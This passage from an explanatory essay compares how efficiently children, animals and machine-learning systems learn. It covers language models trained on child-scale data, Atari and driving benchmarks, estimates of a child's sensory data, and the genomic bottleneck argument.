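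Acceleration helps make sense of the BabyLM scores. A toddler who has heard 10 million words is only beginning to put words together, while a model trained on the same number already passes most of the grammar pairs. By age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite. GPT-BERT's score rose only five points between 10 million and 100 million words. Children may well start out behind models and then overtake them, in which case the efficiency gap develops during children's first few years. Nobody has given toddlers and models the same test, though, and toddlers may understand more grammar than they can show.

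### What linguists make of it

Linguists care about these models because of an argument by Noam Chomsky known as the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences to work out certain rules, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. To turn "The girl who is singing is tall" into a question, for example, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might move the first "is" instead and produce "Is the girl who singing is tall?" Chomsky's followers say that children settle on the rule based on structure, even though they seldom hear a sentence that would rule out the one based on word order.

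A network that learned such rules from a child's input, without any built-in grammar, would be strong evidence against the argument. BLiMP is a weak test of this because most of its constructions are common in any text. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65% after 10 million words on PoSH-Bench, a set of pairs built around the disputed constructions. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not improve that result. Other networks trained only on CHILDES also failed to follow the structural rule for questions.

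In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are useless to linguistics. They say that children build sentence structures even without relevant input, whereas models need enormous corpora. They also say that children go through stages of systematic error, using structures that adults never use, and that no model reproduces these stages in training. Their third argument is that models learn "impossible" languages, with rules no human language has, as readily as real ones. They discuss only large models, not ones trained on as many words as a child hears, but results from those child-scale models support part of their case.

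Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that training on strings of words does not limit a model to facts about strings, any more than learning from sound limits a child to facts about sound. They accept that learning requires biases but deny that these must be strict rules specific to language, since large networks learn grammar with softer, more general biases, such as a tendency to relate words that are close together.

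The evidence on impossible languages is mixed. Futrell and Mahowald point to experiments, which Mahowald helped conduct, in which models found every altered version of English harder to learn than real English. Bolhuis and colleagues cite others in which models learned backwards English just as well as normal English. Both sides also cite the same 2003 study of people. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that real and impossible rules engaged the brain differently, while Futrell and Mahowald stress that the volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If people can also learn impossible languages, a model's ability to learn them does not distinguish it from people.

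The critics have the better evidence so far on the narrower question of what can be learned from a child's input. Large models show that a learner without a built-in grammar can learn one from trillions of words, but not whether it could do so from 50 million. Still, a failure by GPT-2 does not show that children are born with grammar, because these networks are small, learn only from text, and represent only a few of the many possible ways to learn. Bazin and colleagues also conclude that the models neither refute nor establish Chomsky's argument.

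The training objective may matter as much as the amount of text. In an experiment Futrell and Mahowald describe, networks with a more realistic training objective learned the structural rule for questions from the same data that had led earlier networks to the word-order rule. The data were not child-directed speech, so it is still unknown whether the result would hold for the sentences a child hears.

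## Vision, games and driving: people, animals and machines compared

Researchers can control almost everything a newly hatched chick sees, but not every sentence a child hears, so vision allows closer comparisons with machines than language does. Games also allow close comparisons, because a person and a program can play the same game for the same number of hours, but comparisons of driving are much rougher.

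### Chicks

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatched chicks in the dark and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens for two of its walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees on the screens. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks did well from all 11 new angles, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object.

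Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained neural networks on simulations of what the chicks saw. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around it and recorded 80,000 small images for each of four rearing conditions. Their main network was a vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to patches of an image and assumes little about how images are laid out. It trained without labels, by learning to produce similar outputs for frames less than a third of a second apart and different outputs for other frames, since whatever is in view will probably still be there a moment later.

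Networks of every size matched or beat the chicks. At ten frames a second, the networks' 80,000 training images amount to just over two hours of looking. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal takes in about 430,000 images in its first day, or 3 million in a week at that rate. The networks therefore saw far fewer distinct images than the chicks, though they went through each one 100 times.

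The test was easier for the networks in one respect. To get an answer from a network, the researchers trained a small classifier on top of it with 11,000 labelled pictures of both objects, in the main version from 11 of the 12 angles. The chicks got no labels and never saw the second object in their first week. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the labelled pictures came from a single angle. With no labels they beat chance, which is a weaker result. But the chicks started with brains shaped by evolution and could choose where to look, while the networks started with random parameters and couldn't choose their images. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer doesn't need millions of pictures to learn this skill, but it didn't test any others.

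Animals can learn some things in very few trials. A honeybee will extend its tongue towards a scent after one to three pairings with sugar water, and a rat will avoid a new flavour after a single bout of sickness. Rats are much slower to connect sickness with a light or a sound, which suggests that they learn about flavours quickly because they have a built-in expectation about what makes them ill. Calculating an efficiency gap from these counts would require training a network on the same task.

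### Early game-playing agents

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a network that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, from the pixels on the screen. Agents of this kind estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Each step of play provides a target for the estimate:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

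Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target. Early targets are little better than guesses because they depend on other estimates, and it takes many updates for the effect of a reward to spread back to the estimates for the moves that led to it.

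Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, compared a later version of this agent with 127 people recruited online. They chose two games that the network eventually played better than people (Amidar and Stargunner) and two that it played worse (Frostbite and Venture). Each person played one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, knowing only which keys to use. In all four games, people needed only a few minutes to pass the score the network had reached after 115 hours of play. If "a few minutes" means five, the network needed about 1,400 times as much play to reach that score. In Frostbite and Venture, people also beat the network's final score, which it reached after 920 hours.

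The human curves show each player's best score so far, which makes people look better than their current scores would. As Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge, people can also already see when they start playing, while the network has to learn to. Recognising particular objects seems to matter less. When the researchers blurred the birds and fish in Frostbite, people's scores in their first game did not change significantly. Reading the original manual raised the average first score from 356 to 1,848, and watching someone else play for under a minute and a half raised it to 1,144. The manual and the video are also data, but the network had no way to use them. More general knowledge matters a great deal. Knoche describes a later experiment in which disguising most of a game's visual cues raised the time people needed from under 2 minutes to over 20.

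The most extreme figures come from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II, in 2019. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes each, and then played against copies of itself. Knoche estimates the amount of self-play from the training speed that DeepMind reported. Twelve learners each took in about 25,000 new steps a second for 44 days (3.8 million seconds), and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time:

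$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 3.8 \text{ million} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 13{,}300 \text{ years}$$

Knoche says a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, though "competitive" is a lower standard than Grandmaster. The total for AlphaStar is also split among twelve learners, so each practised for about 1,100 years. DeepMind was trying to win rather than to save data, so AlphaStar might have managed with less. Even so, the gap is probably a factor of about a thousand or more.

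### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k test gives an agent 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games. That is about 1.85 hours of play, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). If A is the agent's score, R the score of random play and H a person's score, then

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - R}{H - R}$$

so random play scores 0 and the person scores 1. The person was a games tester at DeepMind who practised each game for two hours, so the agent and the person had about the same time to learn. This is not a high standard of play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that even agents without this limit on practice average less than 80% of human world records.

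*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that an agent called EfficientZero was the first to beat the human score on both the mean (1.90) and the median (1.16). An early Atari agent had reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games with 500 times as much play. Better methods therefore cut the data needed for a roughly similar overall result several hundredfold, without pretraining.

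One of these methods is replay, in which the agent stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly. It can learn something new from an old step each time, because the target for that step improves as the agent's other estimates improve. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) that the early agent made one training update for every four steps of play, while BBF, a strong agent from 2023, does best with eight updates for every step. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) shows that such heavy reuse makes a few parameters grow out of proportion to the rest, which can leave the network slow to adapt. Designers deal with this by resetting parts of the network during training.

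Another method is planning inside a learned model of the game. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that compresses the screen into a short internal description, then predicts how each action would change that description and how much reward it would bring. Before each move, the agent tries out sequences of actions in this model and picks the most promising one. It then trains itself to choose that action without the search. It also uses the latest version of the model to re-estimate how good past situations were. Early in training the model is unreliable, so the agent relies more on the rewards it actually received.

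EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but its results vary enormously from game to game.

| Game | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
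| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

It beats the person on 15 games and loses on 11. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix together account for more than half of its mean score. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting all the way across a road, and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that random play will almost certainly fail to do this within the time limit. An agent that starts by acting at random may therefore never get a first reward to learn from, whereas a person who sees a chicken beside a busy road can guess that the goal is to cross it.

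Other agents do better on some of these games. BBF beats the human score on Chopper Command and Kangaroo, and *DyMoDreamer* lists an agent that beats it on Freeway. None of the nine agents that Wang and colleagues compare reaches the human score on the other eight games. On Frostbite, EfficientZero V2 scored 1,136 points after 111 minutes, while Tsividis and colleagues' newcomers scored about 1,000 after about five minutes. People therefore reached a similar score roughly 20 times faster, a far smaller advantage than they had over the early agent.

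Progress since 2024 has been modest. The agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* beats the person on 14 games, but its mean score of 1.80 and median of 1.05 are both below EfficientZero V2's. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF and raised its average over the middle half of results from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the compute. Widening a single BBF network to about the same total size instead lowered the score to 0.72.

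### Whether imagined practice counts

Atari 100k counts only the steps an agent takes in the real game, not those it simulates internally. In robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 simulates 32 states for each decision. At that rate, it would simulate about 60 hours of play during two hours of Atari, not counting the searches it repeats on old steps.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count when comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if only 100 of those games had to be real and the rest could have happened "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how the program learns. He argues that a person who plays chess mentally or goes over a memory is mostly not attending to the senses, so for people imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding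 to it. A commenter suggested that people might run subconscious simulations much faster than real life, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

For anyone short of data, the usual practice of counting only real steps is the right one. Imagined games contain no information about the real game beyond what the agent learned from playing it, so Atari 100k shows how much a machine can learn from two hours of play. But Byrnes has a point about what the result implies for premise 3. An agent that needs vast amounts of imagined practice to match a person may still lack something the person has, even if both take the same number of real steps.

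### Unfamiliar games

Atari agents usually learn each game from scratch. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, are a fairer comparison with people because, like people, they have already learned a great deal before they play.

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 12 grid games in which every object appears as a coloured square and the player has to discover the rules. Thirty-two people each played six games in a brain scanner, with nine levels per game and a minute for each level. Eight reasoning models received the same grids as text and learned in context. The researchers also trained EfficientZero V2 and an agent similar to early Atari agents on the games.

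The reasoning models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the Atari-style agent and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of levels, the best reasoning model 65% and the Atari-style agent 28%. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program with hand-built concepts of objects and rules. In this comparison, that program solved 64% of levels. People typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, whereas the reasoning models needed 45 to 88, partly because the smaller ones tended to repeat their first route even after describing a shorter one.

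The models had some advantages. They had no time limit for thinking before each move, they received general hints about grid games, and they stayed on a level until they had won it twice in a row. The step count also excludes the models' pretraining, as it does the volunteers' childhoods. On this test, the gap in adaptation within a session has almost closed, at least when measured by steps to a first win.

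*Code to Control* (2026) shows how much prior knowledge can reduce the practice needed to learn a game. A language model wrote a program to play Pong and revised it based on how it played. After seven calls to the model and 25,312 game steps, the program was winning by 18 points. A standard reinforcement learner used 20 million steps, nearly 800 times as many. Pong is one of the best-known video games, though, so the model's training data probably included a lot about it.

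Models have done much worse at games that depend on sight and timing. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and had 106 people each play ten of them for two minutes a game. Seven models played from screenshots, with the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median person's score (geometric mean across all the games). Models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and struggled most with those that required memory, planning or working out the rules.

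The two results may differ because *Reason to Play* gave the models a tidy text description of each grid and counted steps, while *AI GameStore* made them read images and control fast-moving games. The models Ying and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also about a year old. In November 2026, *Game2Player* reported that the strongest closed models reached about 60% progress on a different set of visual games, but the games and scoring differ too much to show how much of that is improvement.

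### Driving

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Knoche says Waymo has driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads, and Tesla customers have driven 10 billion miles using the company's supervised driving system. The table compares these figures assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour and about 90,000 waking hours in a teenager's first 16 years.

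| Fleet | Hours of driving | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 74 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,700 |

Patel estimates a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, even after counting the teenager's earlier life. Tesla's total fits that estimate, but Waymo's road miles give a gap of less than two orders of magnitude. Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, so the size of the gap depends partly on whether those count. Including them would bring Waymo's ratio close to Tesla's.

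None of these totals is the amount of driving a car needed to learn. Waymo's cars have driven many of their miles since they became good enough to carry passengers, and most miles on any road are uneventful. But counting every waking hour of a childhood as driving experience makes the gap look much smaller. The true gap could be well above or below the figures in the last column.

Knoche's main explanation is that the network has to fit in the memory of the car's computer. A recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), nearly 5,000 times as many. Smaller networks tend to need more data, as noted earlier. Knoche also points out that both companies already train their systems inside learned models of the road, so a lack of imagined practice cannot be the problem.

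This is plausible but untested. A synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter, and people use most of their brains for things other than driving. A company could test the idea by training a much larger network in a data centre, where it would not have to fit in a car, and measuring how many hours of driving it needed. Byrnes doubts that size is the obstacle, and nobody has yet met his challenge to produce a general learner that can learn to drive in 30 hours after a broad education. The gap remains in driving, StarCraft and Atari games such as Private Eye. The chick experiment and the grid games are the clearest cases in which machines have matched an animal or a person with a similar amount of new experience.

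## Whether a child's senses supply the missing data

A three-year-old who has heard about 20 million words has also spent about 12,000 hours looking at things. If what children see, hear and touch counts as training data, they may be learning from a lot of data, and the comparison with language models is unfair.

### LeCun's sum

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made the best-known attempt to count a child's sensory data. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, took two million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours in the first four years:

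$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That is 1,150 terabytes. LeCun compared it with the training data of a language model, 10 trillion tokens that take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each. The child's total is 58 times as large, which he rounds to 50. At this rate, a baby would have received more data than the model in less than 300 waking hours, or about a month.

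LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from watching the world and acting in it, so a model that learns from text will never acquire it. He does not conclude that machines learn as efficiently as people, and in the same lecture he complains that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials". Knoche uses the same kind of calculation to argue that children were never short of data. The calculation matters to both arguments, and several of its inputs are wrong.

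### Correcting the sum

The figure of 10 bytes a second is about eight times too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded cells in guinea pig retinas while showing them films of natural scenes. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds and ran 60 to 100 times. A cell carries information if its firing changes from one moment of the film to the next but stays much the same from one showing to another:

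$$\text{information rate} = \text{total entropy} - \text{noise entropy}$$

Entropy here measures how unpredictable the firing is, in bits per second. The noise part is the unpredictability that remains when the same stimulus is repeated. The seven types of cell averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, which gave about 875,000 bits a second for the whole retina. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so it should send roughly 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits a second per fibre, compared with the 80 LeCun assumed.

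Knoche makes two further corrections. One assumes that the second eye adds only 20%, because both eyes see largely the same scene. The other accounts for the growth of training sets since 2024. The table applies these corrections in turn for a four-year-old, with the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger model.

| Correction | Child's vision (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
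| LeCun's figures | 1,150 | 20 | 58 |
| 10 bits a second per fibre | 144 | 20 | 7 |
| Overlap between the eyes | 86 | 20 | 4 |
| 33 trillion tokens | 86 | 66 | 1.3 |
| Text measured by information | 86 | 16.5 | 5 |

The last correction raises the ratio again. Koch and colleagues measured information, whereas the figure of two bytes per token measures the disk space that text takes up. English carries about one bit of information per character, or four per token, so measuring the text as information too reduces its size fourfold. For a 12-year-old and a slightly larger training set, Knoche gets a ratio of about 15.

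Even a ratio of five probably favours the child too much. The figure of one bit per character counts only the information in English text that a good predictor cannot anticipate. Nobody has applied an equally good predictor to the signals from the eye. Koch and colleagues treated each cell as independent, although neighbouring cells send partly the same information, and their method captures only very short-term patterns in a cell's firing. A child who looks at the same kitchen every morning learns little from most of the bits the eye sends. If a good predictor could anticipate four fifths of those bits, the child would have no more data than the model.

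Other estimates of the eye's output are much lower. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, puts it at a million bits a second, of which only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes. At a million bits a second, four years of seeing produces 7 terabytes of data, less than half the size of the text. At 10,000 bits a second, it produces 72 gigabytes, and the text is more than 200 times larger.

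LeCun has since lowered his ratio. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris in 2026 that the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input each come to about 100 terabytes. His original formula gives nearly that figure for the child if each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten.

### Bits and useful information

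A learner may also gain less from a bit of visual data than from a bit of text. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman suggested to LeCun that language is highly compressed and might contain enough knowledge to build a model of the physical world. LeCun replied that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, perhaps a simulated one, because an environment is much richer than any description of it. He may be right, but his argument is about the kind of data a learner needs and does not depend on the number of bytes.

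LeCun's own research also suggests that most of the bytes are useless to a learner. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that a network cannot usefully predict every pixel of a video because so much detail is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't reveal the texture of the carpet that is about to appear. LeCun's alternative is to train a network to turn each scene into an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, and to predict only that description. If learning to see means discarding most of the input, the size of the input is a poor measure of how much a child learns from it.

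People also act on very little of what they sense. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather at least a billion bits a second, while human behaviour conveys about 10. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each character of English carries about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. At that rate, LeCun's 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. DeepSeek's text contains about 230,000 times as much information.

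That calculation underestimates how much a child can learn, because people can learn things that they never express. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

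Patel estimates that a child receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data between birth and adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, DeepSeek's model was trained on 330 times as many. But 100 billion tokens over 18 years is only about 260 per waking second, so each token would have to represent about 45,000 bits from the eyes, compared with four bits for a token of text. Depending on the unit, a child has either several times more data than a language model or hundreds of thousands of times less. The bandwidth argument shows that a count of words is incomplete, but it cannot establish the size of the efficiency gap.

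### Blind and deaf people

Byrnes points out that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. He estimates, without having checked the figure, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. Removing 99% of the 86 terabytes in the table would leave less than one, far below the 16.5 terabytes of information in the text. If the volume of sensory data explained human intelligence, that loss should put blind people at an enormous disadvantage.

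Studies of blind children largely support him. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed blind children who were slow to start talking but spoke much like sighted children by about age three. One girl had even worked out useful meanings for words about seeing. When an experimenter told her to "look up", she reached upwards with her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. She had learned that looking means exploring with whichever sense a person uses for it.

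Blind children still touch things, move around and hear people talk about what is happening. Their success is strong evidence against the idea that children need a large amount of visual data, but it does not rule out LeCun's claim that a learner needs some contact with a world, for which a few kilobytes a second from the hands might be enough.

Byrnes extends the point to deafblind people, where the evidence is weaker. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, by which time an average child has heard about 10 million words. Many children who are deafblind from birth acquire little language even with intensive teaching, but these children are rare and often have other disabilities, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty comes from missing data.

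Patel's argument from deafness is weaker still. Patel claims that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, yet become fully intelligent. But sign languages are full languages with their own grammar. Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer (1972), in *A Comparison of Sign Language and Spoken Language*, found that people produce about half as many signs per second as words but express ideas at about the same rate. A deaf child whose parents sign therefore gets plenty of language, and counting signs as if they were English words would understate how much.

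But most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom cannot sign when the child is born. These children, who fit Patel's description best, can receive very little language, and this harms them. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, tested whether deaf children understood that another person can hold a false belief. Those with deaf, signing parents did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents lagged behind.

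When a child receives data may matter more than how much the child receives in total. Elissa Newport (1990), in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning*, compared adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who had signed from birth had the best command of its grammar, followed by those who started between the ages of four and six, and then by those who started after 12. The late learners had seen an enormous amount of signing, so a shortage of data cannot explain their errors. Early experience seems to have an effect that the same experience cannot have later, and counting words or bytes would not reveal this.

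### Learning from a child's point of view

LeCun notes in a lecture that YouTube users upload 16,000 hours of video every 30 minutes. Developers can therefore easily collect as much video as a four-year-old has seen, but getting machines to learn from it is harder. LeCun spent at least ten years trying to train networks by having them predict video, and he now says that learning from video is "much harder than from text".

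Some researchers use video from cameras mounted on children's heads to test how much a network can learn from what a child sees. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one child, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and included 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their network learned to produce similar outputs for a frame and an utterance from the same moment, much as the chick networks did for neighbouring frames.

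The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's world, one of which showed the object it named. The network chose correctly 62% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so that words no longer matched scenes, the score fell almost to chance. A general-purpose network can therefore learn what some words refer to from a tiny sample of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of objects. But it scored only about 35% when the pictures showed objects on plain backgrounds instead of in familiar scenes, whereas a two-year-old would recognise a ball in a shop as easily as the one at home.

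In 2021 Emin Orhan estimated that a network would need between a million and a billion years of video to recognise objects as well as an adult, based on experiments that increased only the amount of video. *Scaling May Be All You Need for Achieving Human-Level Object Recognition Capacity with Human-Like Visual Experience* (Orhan, 2023) also increased the size of the network and the sharpness of the images, and lowered the estimate to 20,000 hours, about five years of a child's waking life at LeCun's rate. This is an extrapolation from at most 5,000 hours of video and a network a quarter of the size that Orhan thinks necessary, and researchers still have to teach the network the names of the categories with labelled pictures. Even so, the drop from a million years to five shows that the earlier estimate was a poor guide to the limits of deep learning.

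Results from a larger set of recordings are less encouraging. Bria Long and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView Dataset*, collected 493 hours of sharper video from children between six months and five years old. Networks trained on more of this video did better at recognising objects, judging depth and picking grammatical sentences, but they did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially in vision. Photographs chosen for a dataset usually show their subjects clearly, whereas a child's camera often records the floor. Children may compensate by choosing where to look, as the chicks could.

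### Adding pictures to small language models

If seeing things helps children learn language, images should help a language model trained on only as many words as a child hears. So far they have helped very little. In one track of the BabyLM Challenge, models learn from 2.9 million images and 100 million words of text. Charpentier and colleagues report that no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' baselines, and that such models "remain difficult to train" in 2025.

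The track's design may be partly to blame. Half of its 100 million words are image captions, which replace half of the conversation, stories and encyclopedia articles in the text-only corpus. Captions describe what is visible in a still photograph, so they contain few questions, arguments or accounts of past events. A model could lose more from this narrower language than it gains from the pictures.

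Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2024), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, found that adding images helped networks learn the meanings of individual words more efficiently, but almost only when the networks had little text. Information about which words occur together sometimes cancelled out the benefit. This fits the evidence from blind children, who can learn what "look" means from how other people use it.

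None of these experiments reproduces a child's years of seeing moving scenes, hearing speech about them and being able to pick things up. Vong and colleagues used recordings from a project that filmed each child for only about two hours a week. Researchers have not yet trained a network on anything close to one child's complete experience, so they cannot say whether the remaining gap comes from the missing 97% of the video or from the way the network learns.

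## What evolution and earlier experience contribute

At birth, a baby's brain already has regions connected to the eyes, ears and muscles, whereas a neural network usually starts with random parameters. A teenager taking a first driving lesson also has about 16 years of earlier experience. One objection to comparisons between people and machines is that they are unfair because they often leave out one or both of these advantages.

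If people learn quickly mainly because of earlier experience, a machine with broad enough training should learn quickly too. If evolution is the main reason, developers will have to work out what it supplied or make up for it with more data.

### How much the genome can hold

The case for evolution's contribution is clearest in animals. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that animals don't learn most of their behaviour. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concedes that people are an outlier, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

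Anything an animal inherits in this way has to fit into its genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

The human brain has some 100 trillion synapses. Zador calculates that it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to, so a complete wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would fill 17,000 genomes. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has ample room to list every connection among the worm's 302 neurons. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has some 300 million times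 as many neurons.

Dwarkesh Patel uses the bottleneck to reject the idea that evolution was humanity's pretraining. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, far more than the genome can hold. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is four times too large, but a smaller genome strengthens his argument.

The limit still leaves room for a lot of information. At four bits per token, 750 megabytes is equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens of text, or about 11 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. The text used to train DeepSeek's larger model contains about 22,000 times as much information as that. Much of the genome's information is used to build the rest of the body, so less is available for the brain.

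Natural selection drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals, by Zador's estimate, which is far more experience than any model has had. But the size of the genome limited how much of the result each generation could inherit.

### What a short description can do

Genes can store rules for wiring the brain, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which is enough to lay out a grid of any size. They can also store rules for how synapses change with use, and drives such as hunger and curiosity that affect what an animal learns. Patel compares evolution's contribution to the choices engineers make before training starts, such as the training settings and the error that training is meant to reduce. Inherited rules and learning often work together. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in their brains immediately begin to form a map of the space, but the pups have to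 learn what is where.

A little prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features, which can combine in about a million ways, might determine whether a mushroom is safe to eat. A learner who assumes nothing can only guess about combinations it hasn't seen, so it has to see about 840,000 of them to be right 90% of the time. A learner who assumes that a single feature decides the matter has only 40 rules to choose from. Each mushroom eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so ten mushrooms are usually enough. That one assumption reduces the data needed by a factor of about 84,000, which is about as large as the efficiency gap in language. If the assumption is false, though, the learner may never find the right answer.

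Engineers use a rule of this kind for images. A convolutional network, whose design comes partly from studies of the visual cortex, applies the same small detector to every part of a picture. Connecting each pixel of a 28-by-28 image to each of 784 units would take about 615,000 parameters, while a shared 3-by-3 detector takes nine.

Zador's laboratory later tested whether a short code can hold a complete skill, not only a general rule. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as the genome of a larger one. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle. They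 then measured how well a newly built network performed before it had any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. The network still played a video game almost perfectly from the start after being compressed 3,570-fold. The *C. elegans* genome may be able to specify each connection separately, but a larger brain would need a code more like this one. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a related experiment in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connections between types of neuron. The resulting networks had an innate ability to control movement.

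These results qualify Patel's argument. A genome cannot store trillions of arbitrary parameters, but it may be able to encode them if they follow a compact pattern. However, Shuvaev and colleagues' compression is far short of 600,000-fold, and they copied what each network learned back into its genome, which natural selection cannot do.

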